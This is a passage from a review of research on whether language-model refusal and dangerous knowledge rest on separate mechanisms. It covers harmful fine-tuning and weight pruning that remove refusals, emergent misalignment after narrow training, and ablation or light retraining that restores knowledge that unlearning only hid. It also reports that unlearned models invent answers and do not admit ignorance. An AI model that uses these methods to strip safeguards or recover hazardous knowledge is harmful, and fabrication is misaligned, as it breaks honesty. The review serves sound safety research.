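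Lee and colleagues also found that the scores had shifted. Suppose harmful prompts score 7 and 8, harmless ones score 2 and 3, and the classifier labels anything above 5 harmful. If training lowers every score by 4, the ranking stays perfect but the classifier now labels everything harmless. The actual shift had a similar effect, and accuracy with the original cut-off was 60% or lower in 49 of 72 comparisons. The information was still present, but any later part of the network that relied on the old cut-off would have misclassified prompts. This is hard to reconcile with the nearly constant signal that Zhao and colleagues found, though the two groups measured it differently.

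### Where the damage is

Lee and colleagues then looked for the damage by copying activations from the original model into the fine-tuned one, one layer at a time, while it read the prompt and wrote its reply. Copying an early layer had no effect, but copying a layer beyond a certain depth abruptly restored refusal, even though the layers after it had also been fine-tuned on harmful data. Those later layers could evidently still produce a refusal given the right input.

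This suggests defending the model by freezing every layer up to that depth, so that training cannot change them. Lee and colleagues froze those layers and repeated the training with 100 harmful examples. Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate on harmful requests still fell from more than 90% to at most 1%, even with 18 of its 32 layers frozen. Refusal was also near zero in the other five models. When the researchers repeated the copying test on Llama, the depth at which refusal returned had moved from layer 15 to layer 27 or 28, well above the frozen layers. Freezing protected Llama when the training used ten harmful examples, but not when it used 25.

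Harmful fine-tuning doesn't act on one fixed part of the model. Many different changes to the weights can stop a model from refusing, and if researchers block one, training produces another. Removing refusal this way can therefore show that it is fragile, but not where in the model it is located.

Freezing increased the share of replies that a safety classifier rated safe even though they contained no standard refusal. Across the six models, this share rose from 7% to 30%, a benefit that refusal rates do not measure. Two-thirds of these replies included an explicit legal or ethical warning. The models no longer refused in the usual way but kept some caution about the content, as a model trained for safe completions might.

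### Whether safety has weights of its own

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, claim to have isolated weights that matter for safety and not for general ability. They gave each weight w in a Llama-2 chat model an importance score,

I = |w · ∂L/∂w|

which estimates how much the loss L would change if w were set to zero. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.2 scores 0.1. They calculated the score once on refusals of harmful requests and once on answers to ordinary instructions. Then they listed the weights that mattered most for refusing, crossed out those that also mattered for ordinary answers, and set the rest to zero.

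Removing less than 3% of the weights in this way raised the success rate of harmful requests to nearly 100%, while average accuracy on six ability tests stayed above 0.5, compared with 0.58 originally. Three of the tests have two answer choices and three have four, so guessing would score about 0.375 on average. A drop from 0.58 to 0.50 would therefore remove roughly two-fifths of the model's margin over guessing.

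A second version of the method gave a clearer result. It breaks each weight matrix into components, called ranks, and removes those that matter for refusing and lie at right angles to those that matter for ordinary answers. After it removed fewer than 100 of 4,096 ranks (about 2.5%), the model complied with 71% of harmful requests in normal use and over 90% under attack, while its accuracy was still 0.58.

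Both results depend on excluding the weights that also matter for other abilities. When Wei and colleagues removed the weights with the highest safety scores without this exclusion, accuracy dropped to about 0.35, which is no better than guessing. Removing only the most important rank cut it to 0.38. Many of the weights that matter most for refusing therefore matter for other abilities too, and the 3% is what remains after excluding them.

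Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*. They studied the updates that training makes to the weights of five Llama and Qwen models. An update is the weights after training minus the weights before, and a standard decomposition ranks its directions by size. They compared the main directions of the updates from training on maths problems, training on harmful answers, and the alignment training that had turned the base model into a chat model.

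To measure how much two sets of directions share, they calculated

overlap = ‖QᵀR‖² / min(k, m)

where Q holds k directions from one update and R holds m from the other. The overlap is 0 if the sets are at right angles and 1 if one contains the other. For single directions it is the square of the cosine, so a cosine of 0.5 gives 0.25, whereas two random directions in 1,000 dimensions average only 0.001.

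The largest overlap was between the harmful update and the maths update. If safety had its own region, the harmful update should overlap most with the alignment update, because one undoes safety and the other builds it.

Ponkshe and colleagues also tried to filter the harm out of an update learned from both useful and harmful data. They trained models on maths problems with 20% harmful data added, which raised Qwen2.5-7B's maths accuracy from 74% to 81% and its harmfulness from 1.30 to 1.96 on a scale from 1 to 5. They then removed the part of the update that lay along the main directions of alignment training. Across the models, the gain in maths and the rise in harmfulness shrank together, so the filter could not remove the harm while keeping the maths gain.

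### Do the two results conflict?

Suppose refusal depends on ten components of a network, seven of which also serve ordinary skills. Researchers who compare the largest directions will mostly find those seven and conclude that safety and ability are mixed. If they first discard whatever ordinary skills use, they will find the other three and conclude that safety can be isolated. Both conclusions would be correct. Wei and colleagues failed to isolate safety when they skipped the discarding step, as one would expect from Ponkshe and colleagues' results.

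Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that safety is not linearly separable in language models, but they tested the directions with the largest effects on weights or activations, and a direction with a smaller effect can still be decisive for safety. Their comparison could easily miss the refusal direction, for example, because activations vary very little along it.

Wei and colleagues identified weights that a finished model needs in order to refuse, but training can stop the model from refusing without changing those weights. When they froze the most safety-relevant weights, 67% of the total, and trained the model on 100 ordinary examples, it still complied with 89% of harmful requests, compared with 94% without freezing. They suggest that training creates new pathways around the old ones, which is consistent with how the damage moved in Lee and colleagues' experiments.

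Wei and colleagues also searched over many settings to find their weights, which is a concern under the sixth condition. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* partly addresses this concern. It applied a similar method to a different target, the weights that help a model write harmful answers once it no longer refuses. Removing about 0.001% of the weights or less sharply reduced such answers and left most abilities intact, though instruction-following suffered. The same method could not isolate factual knowledge, so it does not separate everything it is applied to.

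The separation was also much clearer in chat models than in their base models, and in OLMo-3-7B it grew as post-training went on. Current safety training may therefore create some of the separation that researchers find, and a different training method might produce less of it.

### When narrow training spreads

Fine-tuning can teach a model new behaviour, and the clearest example is what Betley and colleagues (2025) named emergent misalignment. *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2025) summarises their finding that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code led it to give malicious replies to prompts unrelated to code. Later researchers got similar effects from training on medical or legal advice.

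A model that gives malicious replies to harmless questions after fine-tuning has acquired a tendency it did not show before. Lost refusals can't explain these replies, because the questions contained nothing to refuse. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* traces part of this tendency to a small set of weights. Models that had those weights removed before the narrow training still learned the narrow behaviour but misbehaved less elsewhere. In most cases, removing weights found with one training topic also reduced the spread of misbehaviour from another, so different kinds of narrow training seem to act partly through the same weights.

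Mushtaq and colleagues looked for a related effect without using any harmful answers. They trained two models to make their own refusals less likely in a single domain, then measured refusals in seven. The table gives the percentage of requests refused when the target was "safety", a category of requests from general safety tests:

| Domain | Mistral-7B before | Mistral-7B after | Qwen2.5-7B before | Qwen2.5-7B after |
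|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety (the target) | 94 | 37 | 98 | 18 |
| Cybersecurity | 67 | 10 | 93 | 13 |
| Bias | 97 | 40 | 100 | 62 |
| Toxicity | 100 | 97 | 100 | 71 |
| Medical and legal | 46 | 17 | 42 | 33 |

In both models, refusals of cybersecurity requests fell about as much as refusals in the target domain. MMLU scores fell by only 1.1 points in Mistral and 0.2 in Qwen. These drops are small partly because Mushtaq and colleagues kept only versions whose scores on five MMLU subjects fell by less than 3%. Even with that filter, ordinary fine-tuning on harmful answers lowered Qwen's score by 6.2 points.

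The loss of refusals spread less widely when cybersecurity was the target. Mistral's refusals of cybersecurity prompts fell from 67% to 6% and its refusals of safety prompts from 94% to 64%, but its refusals of bias prompts hardly changed. Mushtaq and colleagues found that, in an early layer of Mistral, cybersecurity prompts resembled safety prompts, while safety prompts resembled those of every other domain. That would explain the pattern, although two target domains are too few to establish a rule.

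Zhao and colleagues suggest a compatible explanation, that fine-tuning may act on representations of refusal shared across different kinds of harm. In Qwen2, the refusal direction for hate and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 with the refusal directions for other categories, while the same average between harmfulness directions was 0.6. This explains the loss of refusals better than the malicious replies seen after training on insecure code.

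Mushtaq and colleagues also call the loss of refusals in other domains emergent misalignment, but it is a milder change than the malicious replies that Betley and colleagues reported. Adding examples of refusals from the other domains to the harmful fine-tuning can partly avoid this loss. When Mushtaq and colleagues did this, Mistral still refused only 28% of safety requests, but its refusal rate on bias requests recovered to 96%. With the method that suppresses refusals, that rate recovered only to 57%. Refusals in different domains can be modified separately, at least in part, but only when the training is designed to do so.

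### How selective the lesion is

Harmful fine-tuning is selective in that it reduces refusal but barely affects multiple-choice knowledge. WMDP scores hardly changed in models of very different sizes, even though nothing in the training loss protected them. Fine-tuning is much less selective when models have to write their answers, because the quality of those answers fell. The third condition requires a spared behaviour to stay near its starting level. By that standard, premise 1 holds for what these models know but is doubtful for how well they use that knowledge.

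Harmful fine-tuning is hardly selective among a model's dispositions. Refusals disappear in domains that the training didn't target, and some narrow training makes models respond maliciously to harmless prompts. This does not contradict premise 1, which concerns only refusal and knowledge. It even somewhat supports the broader argument, since several dispositions changed together in Mushtaq and colleagues' models while general knowledge stayed about the same.

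Fine-tuning is less comparable to brain damage than ablation is. When an ablated model complies with a harmful request, it is probably because something is missing. A fine-tuned model that complies may have lost a tendency to refuse or gained a tendency to comply, and its reply looks the same either way. Ablation is therefore the better choice for the first row of the double dissociation, and fine-tuning is more useful for checking whether the knowledge survives a rougher intervention.

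## Does unlearning remove knowledge or only stop the model from using it?

Premise 2 of the argument requires unlearning to impair a model's knowledge of a chosen topic. Unlearning does lower scores on tests of that topic. For example, RMU lowered one model's score on the biology part of WMDP from 64.4% to 29.9%, not far above guessing. But the fourth condition for a double dissociation requires the model to lose the knowledge itself, and a low score cannot show that it has.

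### What unlearning trains a model to do

RMU's loss has one term for the forget set of dangerous texts and one for the retain set:

L = mean‖h − c·u‖² (forget set) + α · mean‖h − h₀‖² (retain set)

Here h is the activation for a token at a chosen layer, and h₀ is the original model's activation for the same token. The vector u has length 1 and a random direction, c sets the length of the target vector, and α sets the weight of the second term.

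Suppose activations had only two dimensions, with u = (0.6, 0.8) and c = 10, so that the target is (6, 8). A token from the forget set with activation (3, 4) adds (6 − 3)² + (8 − 4)² = 25 to the first term, and training reduces this by moving the activation towards (6, 8). A token from the retain set whose activation has drifted from (1, 2) to (1, 3) adds 1 to the second term, and training moves the activation back towards (1, 2).

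Neither term refers to any fact. The first reaches zero when every dangerous text produces the same meaningless vector, whatever the rest of the network stores about the subject. RMU also changes only a few early layers. In the model that Łucki and colleagues studied, it trained three of the 32 layers and left the weights of the 24 after them unchanged. Whatever those later layers stored about biology is still there, but their input no longer identifies the subject of the question. Once a dangerous concept appears in a text, RMU distorts the activations for every later token, and the model writes gibberish.

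Negative preference optimization (NPO) works on the model's answers instead. Let r be the probability of an answer in the forget set under the model in training, divided by its probability under the original model. For each such answer, NPO's loss is

(2/β) · log(1 + r^β)

where β sets how quickly the pressure eases as r falls. With β = 1, an answer contributes 1.39 at the start, when r is 1, and 0.19 once its probability has dropped to a tenth. The loss cannot go below zero, so training stops pushing on answers that have become very unlikely. An older method, gradient ascent, runs ordinary learning in reverse without any such floor, and it breaks models sooner. Łucki and colleagues still had to add a retain term to NPO, because without one it ruined the model's general performance too.

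They compared both methods with direct preference optimization (DPO), an ordinary way to train refusals. DPO learns from pairs of replies. For each dangerous question, the researchers paired the right answer with a stock refusal and made the refusal the preferred reply. The loss for a pair is

(1/β) · log(1 + (r/s)^β)

where s is the same ratio as r, but for the refusal. Training can lower this loss by making the right answer less likely or the refusal more likely. NPO keeps only the first half of that, so it makes the right answer less likely and puts nothing in its place.

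### Bringing the answers back by taking something away

Few people would claim that refusal training deletes knowledge, so the DPO model's results on the same test show what suppression looks like. All three models are versions of Zephyr-7B. The RMU version was already public, and Łucki and colleagues trained the other two.

They then tried to restore the answers with directional ablation. At each layer, they compared the original model's average activation on dangerous questions with the altered model's, and removed the direction in which the two differed. This direction marks whatever the training had changed, so it need not be the refusal direction. The original model scored 64.4% on WMDP biology and 58.1% on MMLU. The altered models scored as follows, in percent:

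| Training | WMDP biology | WMDP biology after ablation | Share of the loss recovered | MMLU | MMLU after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9 | 64.7 | 101 | 57.1 | 57.3 |
| NPO | 29.5 | 45.1 | 45 | 52.1 | 45.6 |
| DPO (refusal) | 27.9 | 50.7 | 62 | 49.7 | 46.7 |

RMU had lowered the model's score by 34.5 points, and ablation raised it by 34.8. Ablation only subtracts, and it uses the same directions for every question. One averaged direction per layer cannot contain the answers to 1,273 questions, so the knowledge must still have been in the RMU model's weights.

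The directions came from a comparison with the original model, which could answer the questions, so Łucki and colleagues repeated the ablation without it. They instead compared the RMU model's activations on dangerous questions with those on harmless text. The score still rose to between 52.5% and 54.6%, recovering 66% to 72% of the points lost to unlearning.

The NPO result is harder to interpret. Ablation recovered less of the loss than it did after refusal training, and Łucki and colleagues see signs of deeper unlearning. But NPO had already lowered the model's MMLU score by 6 points, and ablation lowered it by another 6.5. If ablation damaged general knowledge that much, it probably damaged some of the biology knowledge too, so the 45% may understate how much the weights still held before ablation.

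In cybersecurity, ablation recovered 93% of the accuracy lost to RMU but only 37% of the accuracy lost to DPO. Ablation at every layer of the NPO model left its MMLU score at 25.6%, about what guessing would give. The recovery percentages are less reliable here because the original model scored only 42.6% on the cybersecurity questions, where guessing would give 25%, so unlearning had little accuracy to remove.

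Removing weights had a similar effect. Łucki and colleagues used Wei and colleagues' method to set to zero the weights that mattered on the forget set but not on MMLU. Removing 0.9% of the RMU model's weights raised its biology score from 29.9% to 54.0%. Slightly larger cuts raised the DPO model's score to 50.4% and the NPO model's to 40.4%. Deleting weights cannot teach a model biology, so the result makes more sense if the unlearning training had added something that blocked the answers, whereas neuropsychologists assume that an injury adds nothing new.

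Inspecting the activations directly would have been misleading here. The logit lens converts the activations at an intermediate layer into next-token probabilities, as though that layer were the last. At the best layer it reached 48.2% on the DPO model, 38.6% on the NPO model and 31.8% on the RMU model. By this measure RMU had removed the knowledge most thoroughly, yet ablation restored all of it. RMU scrambles the activations early, so the logit lens can't read the knowledge from later layers even if their weights still contain it. Internal measurements are therefore good evidence under the fourth condition when they find knowledge, but only weak evidence of removal when they don't.

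### Recovery after a little training

Łucki and colleagues also trained the altered models on ten examples from the retain set, which covers general biology and excludes the dangerous topics. The RMU model rose to 61.6%, recovering 92% of the accuracy it had lost. The DPO model rose to 57.0%, recovering 80%, and the NPO model to 52.7%, recovering 66%. MMLU scores changed by less than 2 points. With 1,000 examples, all three models recovered completely.

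With ten examples, the RMU model gave about 400 more correct answers, which ten texts on other subjects could hardly have taught it. With a thousand texts, general biology might help a model work out some of the answers, so the NPO model's full recovery could be partly relearning. Ablation doesn't rule that out, because it had restored less than half of the lost performance.

### Testing facts that the training did not include

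Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed an experiment to separate recovery from relearning. They define the answer to a question as removed if the weights would have been the same had the answer been different. For example, if an unlearning method has removed the fact that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, the weights after unlearning should be the same as if the organization had been founded in 1949, apart from random variation in training.

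In symbols, removal means that

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the answer, θ stands for the weights after the original training and U(θ) for the weights after unlearning. The mutual information I is the uncertainty about Y minus the uncertainty that remains for someone who has the weights. If 1948 and 1949 are equally likely beforehand, the uncertainty is 1 bit. Weights that reveal the answer for certain carry the whole bit. Weights that allow only an 80% confident guess leave 0.72 bits of uncertainty, so they carry 0.28. The definition applies only to facts that nobody could work out from general knowledge.

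Measuring this directly would require many models trained on alternative histories, so Deeb and Roger estimate it. They make a model unlearn a set of facts, split the set into two parts, T and V, then train the model on T and test it on V. The facts have to be independent of one another. For example, knowing that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 doesn't help anyone date the release of Pac-Man to 1980. Training on T therefore cannot teach the model the answers to V. If it improves those answers anyway, they must still have been in the weights, and the training must have undone a general suppression of facts of this kind.

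Deeb and Roger mainly used Llama 3 8B and tested RMU, training on random wrong answers, and gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary learning on the retain set. The facts came from dated events of the 20th century, MMLU, and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. For the main results, they used only models whose accuracy on retained subjects had dropped by no more than 5%. They measured

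recovery rate = (unlearned model's accuracy on V after training on T) / (original model's accuracy on V after the same training)

and found rates of at least 88% for every method on facts learned in pre-training.

This recovery rate counts lucky guesses, so it would not be zero even if unlearning removed all the knowledge. Suppose the original model scored 80%. A model that had lost the facts would score 25% by guessing, which is a recovery rate of 31%. At a recovery rate of 88%, the unlearned model would score 70.4%, and its margin over guessing would be about 83% of the original model's margin. Most of the knowledge would therefore have remained, though slightly less than 88% suggests.

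Stronger unlearning apparently left most of the facts in the weights too. Even when RMU was strong enough to reduce accuracy on retained subjects to 25%, training on T restored high accuracy on the dated events.

### How well the design rules out relearning

The design depends on T teaching nothing about V. To check this, Deeb and Roger made up random birthdays for invented people. They took a model that had not been trained on any of these birthdays and trained it on the ones in T. It scored 31.2% on V, which is not much above guessing for a test of 157 questions, especially as this was the highest of several attempts.

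However, that check used invented facts, and the high recovery rates concern real ones. Multiple-choice questions can also contain clues that let a model pick the right answer without knowing the subject. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP biology. Training on T could teach a model to use such a clue, which would raise its score on V. This may explain part of the recovery on WMDP, but not the recovery on dated events, where the choices are all years close together. It also doesn't explain why ablation restored the RMU model's score without any training.

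The one clear exception was the birthdays, which Deeb and Roger taught the model by fine-tuning before unlearning them. RMU again had a high recovery rate, but the other two methods had rates below 35%, roughly what guessing would give. This shows that the experiment doesn't always recover unlearned facts, which makes the high recovery rates elsewhere more convincing. Facts learned in a late, short round of training may be easier to remove than facts from pre-training. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes superficial changes that are easy to reverse, but they tested only one set of fine-tuned facts.

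Failing to recover the facts in V would not prove that the knowledge was gone. If unlearning hid each fact in a different part of the network, restoring the facts in T would not restore those in V. Deeb and Roger tried to create a case like this. They taught a model birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them by training only the second half, so the first half still held them all. Accuracy fell to 35% on the unlearned birthdays and stayed at 82% on the others, so unlearning had hidden particular people's birthdays, not birthdays in general. Training on T brought accuracy on the unlearned ones back to 83%. The method can evidently detect quite selective hiding, at least when researchers create it artificially.

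This method cannot test capabilities such as writing code, because they don't divide into independent facts. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) raises a related difficulty. Even after unlearning removes a dangerous procedure, a model may be able to reconstruct it from harmless knowledge it has kept. Its score on the topic could then recover even though the original information was gone.

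### Why a model's answers cannot settle the question

Some researchers don't require unlearning to remove knowledge from the model. Barez and colleagues count both suppression and removal as forgetting, as long as the system can no longer express or use the knowledge. Deeb and Roger also accept that safety may only require making information hard enough to access. But to show that safety and capability rely on separate mechanisms, unlearning would have to remove the knowledge.

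Many tests of unlearning don't distinguish between removing knowledge and stopping the model from using it. *K-Bench* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that two widely used tests, TOFU and MUSE, check only the model's answer and count a refusal as forgetting. Its own test trains invented personal details into a model's weights, applies an unlearning method, and then runs the model as an agent that reasons and uses tools. The test checks for the details in the agent's reasoning, tool calls and summaries as well as its answers. None of twenty published methods was shown to remove the details from the weights. One method selectively stopped them from appearing, but it works by corrupting the model's input. Another, based on refusal training, also resisted extraction, but there was no proof that the details were gone. The test examines only what the agent produces, so it can detect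 leaked details but can't prove that none remain in the weights.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) show in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that even perfect behaviour would not prove that a model had lost the knowledge. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another, the "oracle", on English alone. The oracle never learned Korean, so it behaves exactly as a model that had forgotten Korean should. They then trained the bilingual model to match the oracle's output probabilities on both languages, until the two models' outputs were almost indistinguishable.

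The researchers then trained both the oracle and the formerly bilingual model on Korean, and the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. A third model, which started from random weights and learned to copy the same oracle, learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle. All three had behaved alike before the Korean training, so the difference must lie in what their weights contained. The researchers found the same pattern in arithmetic with models meant to keep addition and subtraction but lose multiplication and division.

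Relearning speed is therefore informative when researchers can compare the model with one that never had the knowledge. But *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) describes a method that could slow relearning even in a model that still has the knowledge. It weakens the gradients through which a model would acquire a capability by pushing the inputs of selected units into a range where their output is almost flat. The slope of SiLU, the activation function it uses, is 0.5 at an input of 0 and about −0.0004 at an input of −10, so training barely changes the weights feeding into such a unit.

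### Models that never learned the material

The surest way to keep knowledge out of a model is never to train the model on it. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, one on ordinary text and the others on text with dangerous biology filtered out. Their stricter filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on other subjects, but they performed at chance on questions about dangerous biology when they had to judge each possible answer separately.

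The filtered models' ignorance also lasted through further training. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia did not raise their scores on dangerous biology, and they resisted up to 10,000 steps of deliberate training on 305 million tokens of relevant science. O'Brien and colleagues compared them with models that had undergone circuit breaking, a method related to RMU that pushes activations on harmful text toward right angles with their original values. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia, however, quickly undid circuit breaking.

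O'Brien and colleagues also gave models a passage containing the answer along with each question. The filtered models did well, since a model that merely lacks a fact can still find it in the passage. Filtered models that had also undergone circuit breaking did badly. Since the passage supplied the facts they lacked, circuit breaking must interfere with how a model handles the topic. A similar open-book test would be a simple way to check other unlearning methods.

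Filtering differs from a lesion, however, because the model never had the knowledge and nobody altered a finished system. The filtered and unfiltered models are more like two people with different educations than one person before and after an injury. The comparison does show that a model can have broad general knowledge without this particular knowledge. But it cannot fill the second row of the double dissociation, partly because O'Brien and colleagues did not give these models the usual instruction training, so they had no trained refusals that filtering could leave intact.

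Distillation, in which one model learns to copy another's outputs, gives a similar result. Lee and colleagues applied ordinary unlearning to a model and then trained a new, randomly initialised model to copy it. The copy learned what the unlearned model could still do, but mostly did not pick up the skill that unlearning had suppressed. In some cases, further training taught the copy that skill almost as slowly as it taught a model that had never seen the data. The skill was not removed from either model, since the original still has it and the copy never did.

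A cheaper version of the method damages the unlearned model and repairs it, without starting again from nothing. It replaces each weight w with

(1 − α)w + αβn

where n is random noise, α sets how much of the old weight to give up and β scales the noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.5 and a noise value of 1 give 0.2 + 0.06 = 0.26. The damaged model then learns to copy its undamaged self. More damage makes relearning slower but the repair more expensive.

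This method damages a trained model broadly, and what survives depends on what the repair training restores. It also preserves less of the model's general ability. When Lee and colleagues tried it on Gemma-2-2B, the model resisted relearning WMDP material better than after unlearning alone, but its MMLU score fell by an average of 4.88 points. They attribute the drop to too little repair training.

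### Knowledge in weights that researchers can cut out

To remove knowledge more cleanly, researchers would need it to sit in known weights that they could then remove. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, arranged this from the start of training. They set aside a small part of each layer in a model trained on Wikipedia. Training on articles labelled as biology changed only that part. For some of the other articles, they switched the part off so the rest of the network learned to work without it. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

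They then measured how many steps of training on biology text each model needed to predict such text as well as an ordinary model does. A model unlearned with RMU needed 50 steps. The model without its reserved weights needed 350, as many as a model that had never seen articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment. By this measure, removing the weights had removed the knowledge. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) uses a similar method to confine memorised passages to weights that researchers can later remove.

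Setting the reserved weights to zero does remove part of a trained network. But Shilov and colleagues designed the network so that biology knowledge could be removed this way, so the result shows that training can separate biology from other knowledge, not that ordinary training does. Their model was also tiny by current standards, with 254 million weights, and too small for a meaningful WMDP score.

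*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a lesion in an ordinary model. Its method, REX, applies to mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks (experts) and a router sends each token to a few of them. REX adds new experts to a trained model and then trains it further. During this training, dangerous texts change only the new experts, general texts change only the old ones, and the router learns to send dangerous material to the new ones. REX then removes the new experts and applies a light round of RMU to the remaining model.

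In Qwen3.5, this lowered the WMDP biology score from 83.2% to 32.4%. Putting the new experts back, with no other change to the model, raised it to 80.8%, so those experts held much of the knowledge. Jin and colleagues also ran a control that most unlearning studies lack. In another model, Intern-S2, they removed the same number of original experts, chosen at random. The biology score stayed at about 79%, whereas removing the new experts lowered it to 64.3%. MMLU was about 82% in both cases.

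That control also shows how much REX still relies on suppression. Cutting out the new experts lowered Intern-S2's score from 79.4% to 64.3%, and the round of RMU that followed lowered it to 29.6%. About 15 points of the 50-point drop therefore came from cutting out the experts and 35 from RMU, which other experiments have found to hide knowledge.

Further training had very different effects on REX and on RMU alone. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned both on 250 million tokens of general instructions, leaving out the life sciences. These are the WMDP biology scores, in percent:

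| Model | Original | RMU | RMU after fine-tuning | REX | REX after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 83.2 | 44.1 | 78.3 | 32.4 | 42.8 |
| Intern-S2 | 83.4 | 37.4 | 82.0 | 29.6 | 55.0 |
| Gemma 4 | 78.9 | 29.2 | 60.8 | 33.6 | 41.3 |

The RMU columns extend Łucki and colleagues' result to much newer models. In two of the three, training on unrelated material restored nearly everything. The REX columns are less comparable because Jin and colleagues put the removable experts back before this training and cut them out again afterwards. Any dangerous knowledge that returned could therefore be stored in those experts and removed with them. Someone who downloaded the public version would not have those experts. The figures show that a developer can keep training a model without bringing the knowledge back, but they don't measure how well the public version would resist someone else's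 training.

REX also made the models worse at some ordinary biology. Ten biology and health subjects make up 15% of MMLU's questions but account for 57–75% of the fall in MMLU score across the three models. Dangerous biology is evidently easier to separate from history or law than from the rest of biology.

REX satisfies the fourth condition better than RMU does, because removing the experts removes part of the knowledge and restoring them brings it back. It does worse on the sixth, which requires that nobody selected the intervention for producing the pattern. Jin and colleagues describe dangerous and general knowledge as mixed together in the original weights, and they had to train the model to separate the two before they could remove the dangerous knowledge.

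## Does unlearning leave the model's dispositions as they were?

Premise 2 also requires that unlearning leave refusal intact. There is much less evidence on this than on whether the knowledge is gone, because after unlearning, researchers usually test only the model's remaining knowledge and fluency.

### What unlearning studies measure

Li and colleagues did not test refusal when they introduced RMU, and the usual standard for judging unlearning has changed little since. In *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), an ideal model scores about 25% on WMDP and as well as the original on MMLU. Barez and colleagues list five things to check after unlearning: whether it covers other wordings of the material, whether harmless abilities survive, what resources it takes, whether it resists attacks, and whether it resists relearning. They do not list refusal, honesty or tone.

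WMDP cannot fill the gap. Its questions are harmless by design, so it cannot directly measure a model's alignment, as Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025) point out in *SoSBENCH*.

*LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) is a partial exception, since it adds TruthfulQA to its tests to see whether unlearning makes a model less truthful. *Eraser* (2024) is another. It collects the original model's refusals of harmful questions and trains the model to keep giving similar ones while it unlearns, evidently because refusals were not expected to survive otherwise. Under the sixth condition, refusals preserved by this kind of training are weaker evidence of separation.

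### Dangerous requests on other subjects

Premise 2 needs a study that measures refusal outside the unlearned topic, before and after unlearning. Mushtaq and colleagues measured refusals in seven domains, but what they unlearned was refusal itself. Jiang and colleagues come closest. Their benchmark has 3,000 dangerous requests, 500 in each of six sciences, and GPT-5 judges whether each reply breaks a safety policy. They ran it on two models before and after RMU. These are the percentages of replies that broke the policy:

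| Subject | Zephyr-7B | Zephyr-7B after RMU | Mixtral-8x7B | Mixtral-8x7B after RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 93.0 | 87.0 | 79.2 | 57.2 |
| Chemistry | 75.0 | 77.8 | 67.0 | 65.8 |
| Medicine | 91.0 | 90.6 | 84.2 | 83.2 |
| Pharmacology | 98.0 | 97.8 | 96.0 | 97.4 |
| Physics | 91.4 | 92.2 | 77.4 | 80.4 |
| Psychology | 93.6 | 92.4 | 79.6 | 80.8 |

Only the biology figures clearly changed, since with 500 requests per subject, differences of up to about three points could be chance. Jiang and colleagues list chemistry among the unlearned subjects, but Li and colleagues applied their method only to biology and cybersecurity. If these are the models Li and colleagues released, that would explain why the chemistry figures barely moved.

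Jiang and colleagues are disappointed that the gain in safety did not spread to other subjects. The same figures weakly support premise 2, since unlearning biology did not make either model noticeably more dangerous on those subjects. But before unlearning, Zephyr already broke the policy in 90% of its replies and Mixtral in 81%, so neither had much of a safety disposition to lose.

Refusals and useless answers also score the same on this measure, because neither breaks the policy. Mixtral's 22-point fall in biology could therefore come from ignorance, garbled output or more refusals. Ignorance or garbling seems more likely, because the fall occurs only in the subject that RMU targets and RMU does not train a model to refuse.

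In a check separate from their unlearning comparison, Jiang and colleagues tried to determine whether five models gave safe replies because of alignment or because they lacked the relevant knowledge. They took the scientific terms from each dangerous request and asked the model whether it knew enough to answer harmless questions about them. The models mostly answered yes, so Jiang and colleagues attribute most of the safe replies to alignment. This check relies on the models' own reports of what they know, and a model altered by RMU might report having knowledge it can no longer use.

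Some unlearning methods make models refuse questions on topics close to the forgotten one. JensUn trains a model to answer "No idea" to questions about the forget set. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) tested the method on 400 questions about neighbouring subjects, each in ten wordings, and found refusals or repeated fragments of refusals in 4.2% of the answers. The rate was 0.5% for questions about space missions and 9.0% for questions related to the Cod Wars, a series of fishing disputes.

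*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) used ten harmless questions that merely contained the word "Challenger" to test a JensUn model that had unlearned the Challenger space shuttle disaster. The model included "No" in six of its answers, but in only two when "challenger" was written in lower case. Capitalization did not change the subject of the questions, so at least some of these refusals look like a response to the word rather than the subject.

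### Honesty about what the model has lost

A model that has lost knowledge of a subject should say so when asked about it. In *Unlearners Can Lie*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) tested whether unlearned models do this. On open-ended questions about the forgotten biology, the original model declined or admitted uncertainty 1.85% of the time, and the version unlearned with RMU did so 1.36% of the time. When asked about Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn because of its heart risks, the RMU model made up a description.

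In Gu and colleagues' tests, unlearning hardly changed a model's honesty on material it was meant to keep. The model endorsed its own earlier answers 89.6% of the time after unlearning, up from 87.9%, and resisted misleading examples 51.6% of the time, down from 53.4%.

One could read the results on the forgotten topic as evidence that a disposition survived unlearning. The original and unlearned models both almost never admitted ignorance. But unlearning removed knowledge of the topic, so the same habit now produces more false statements.

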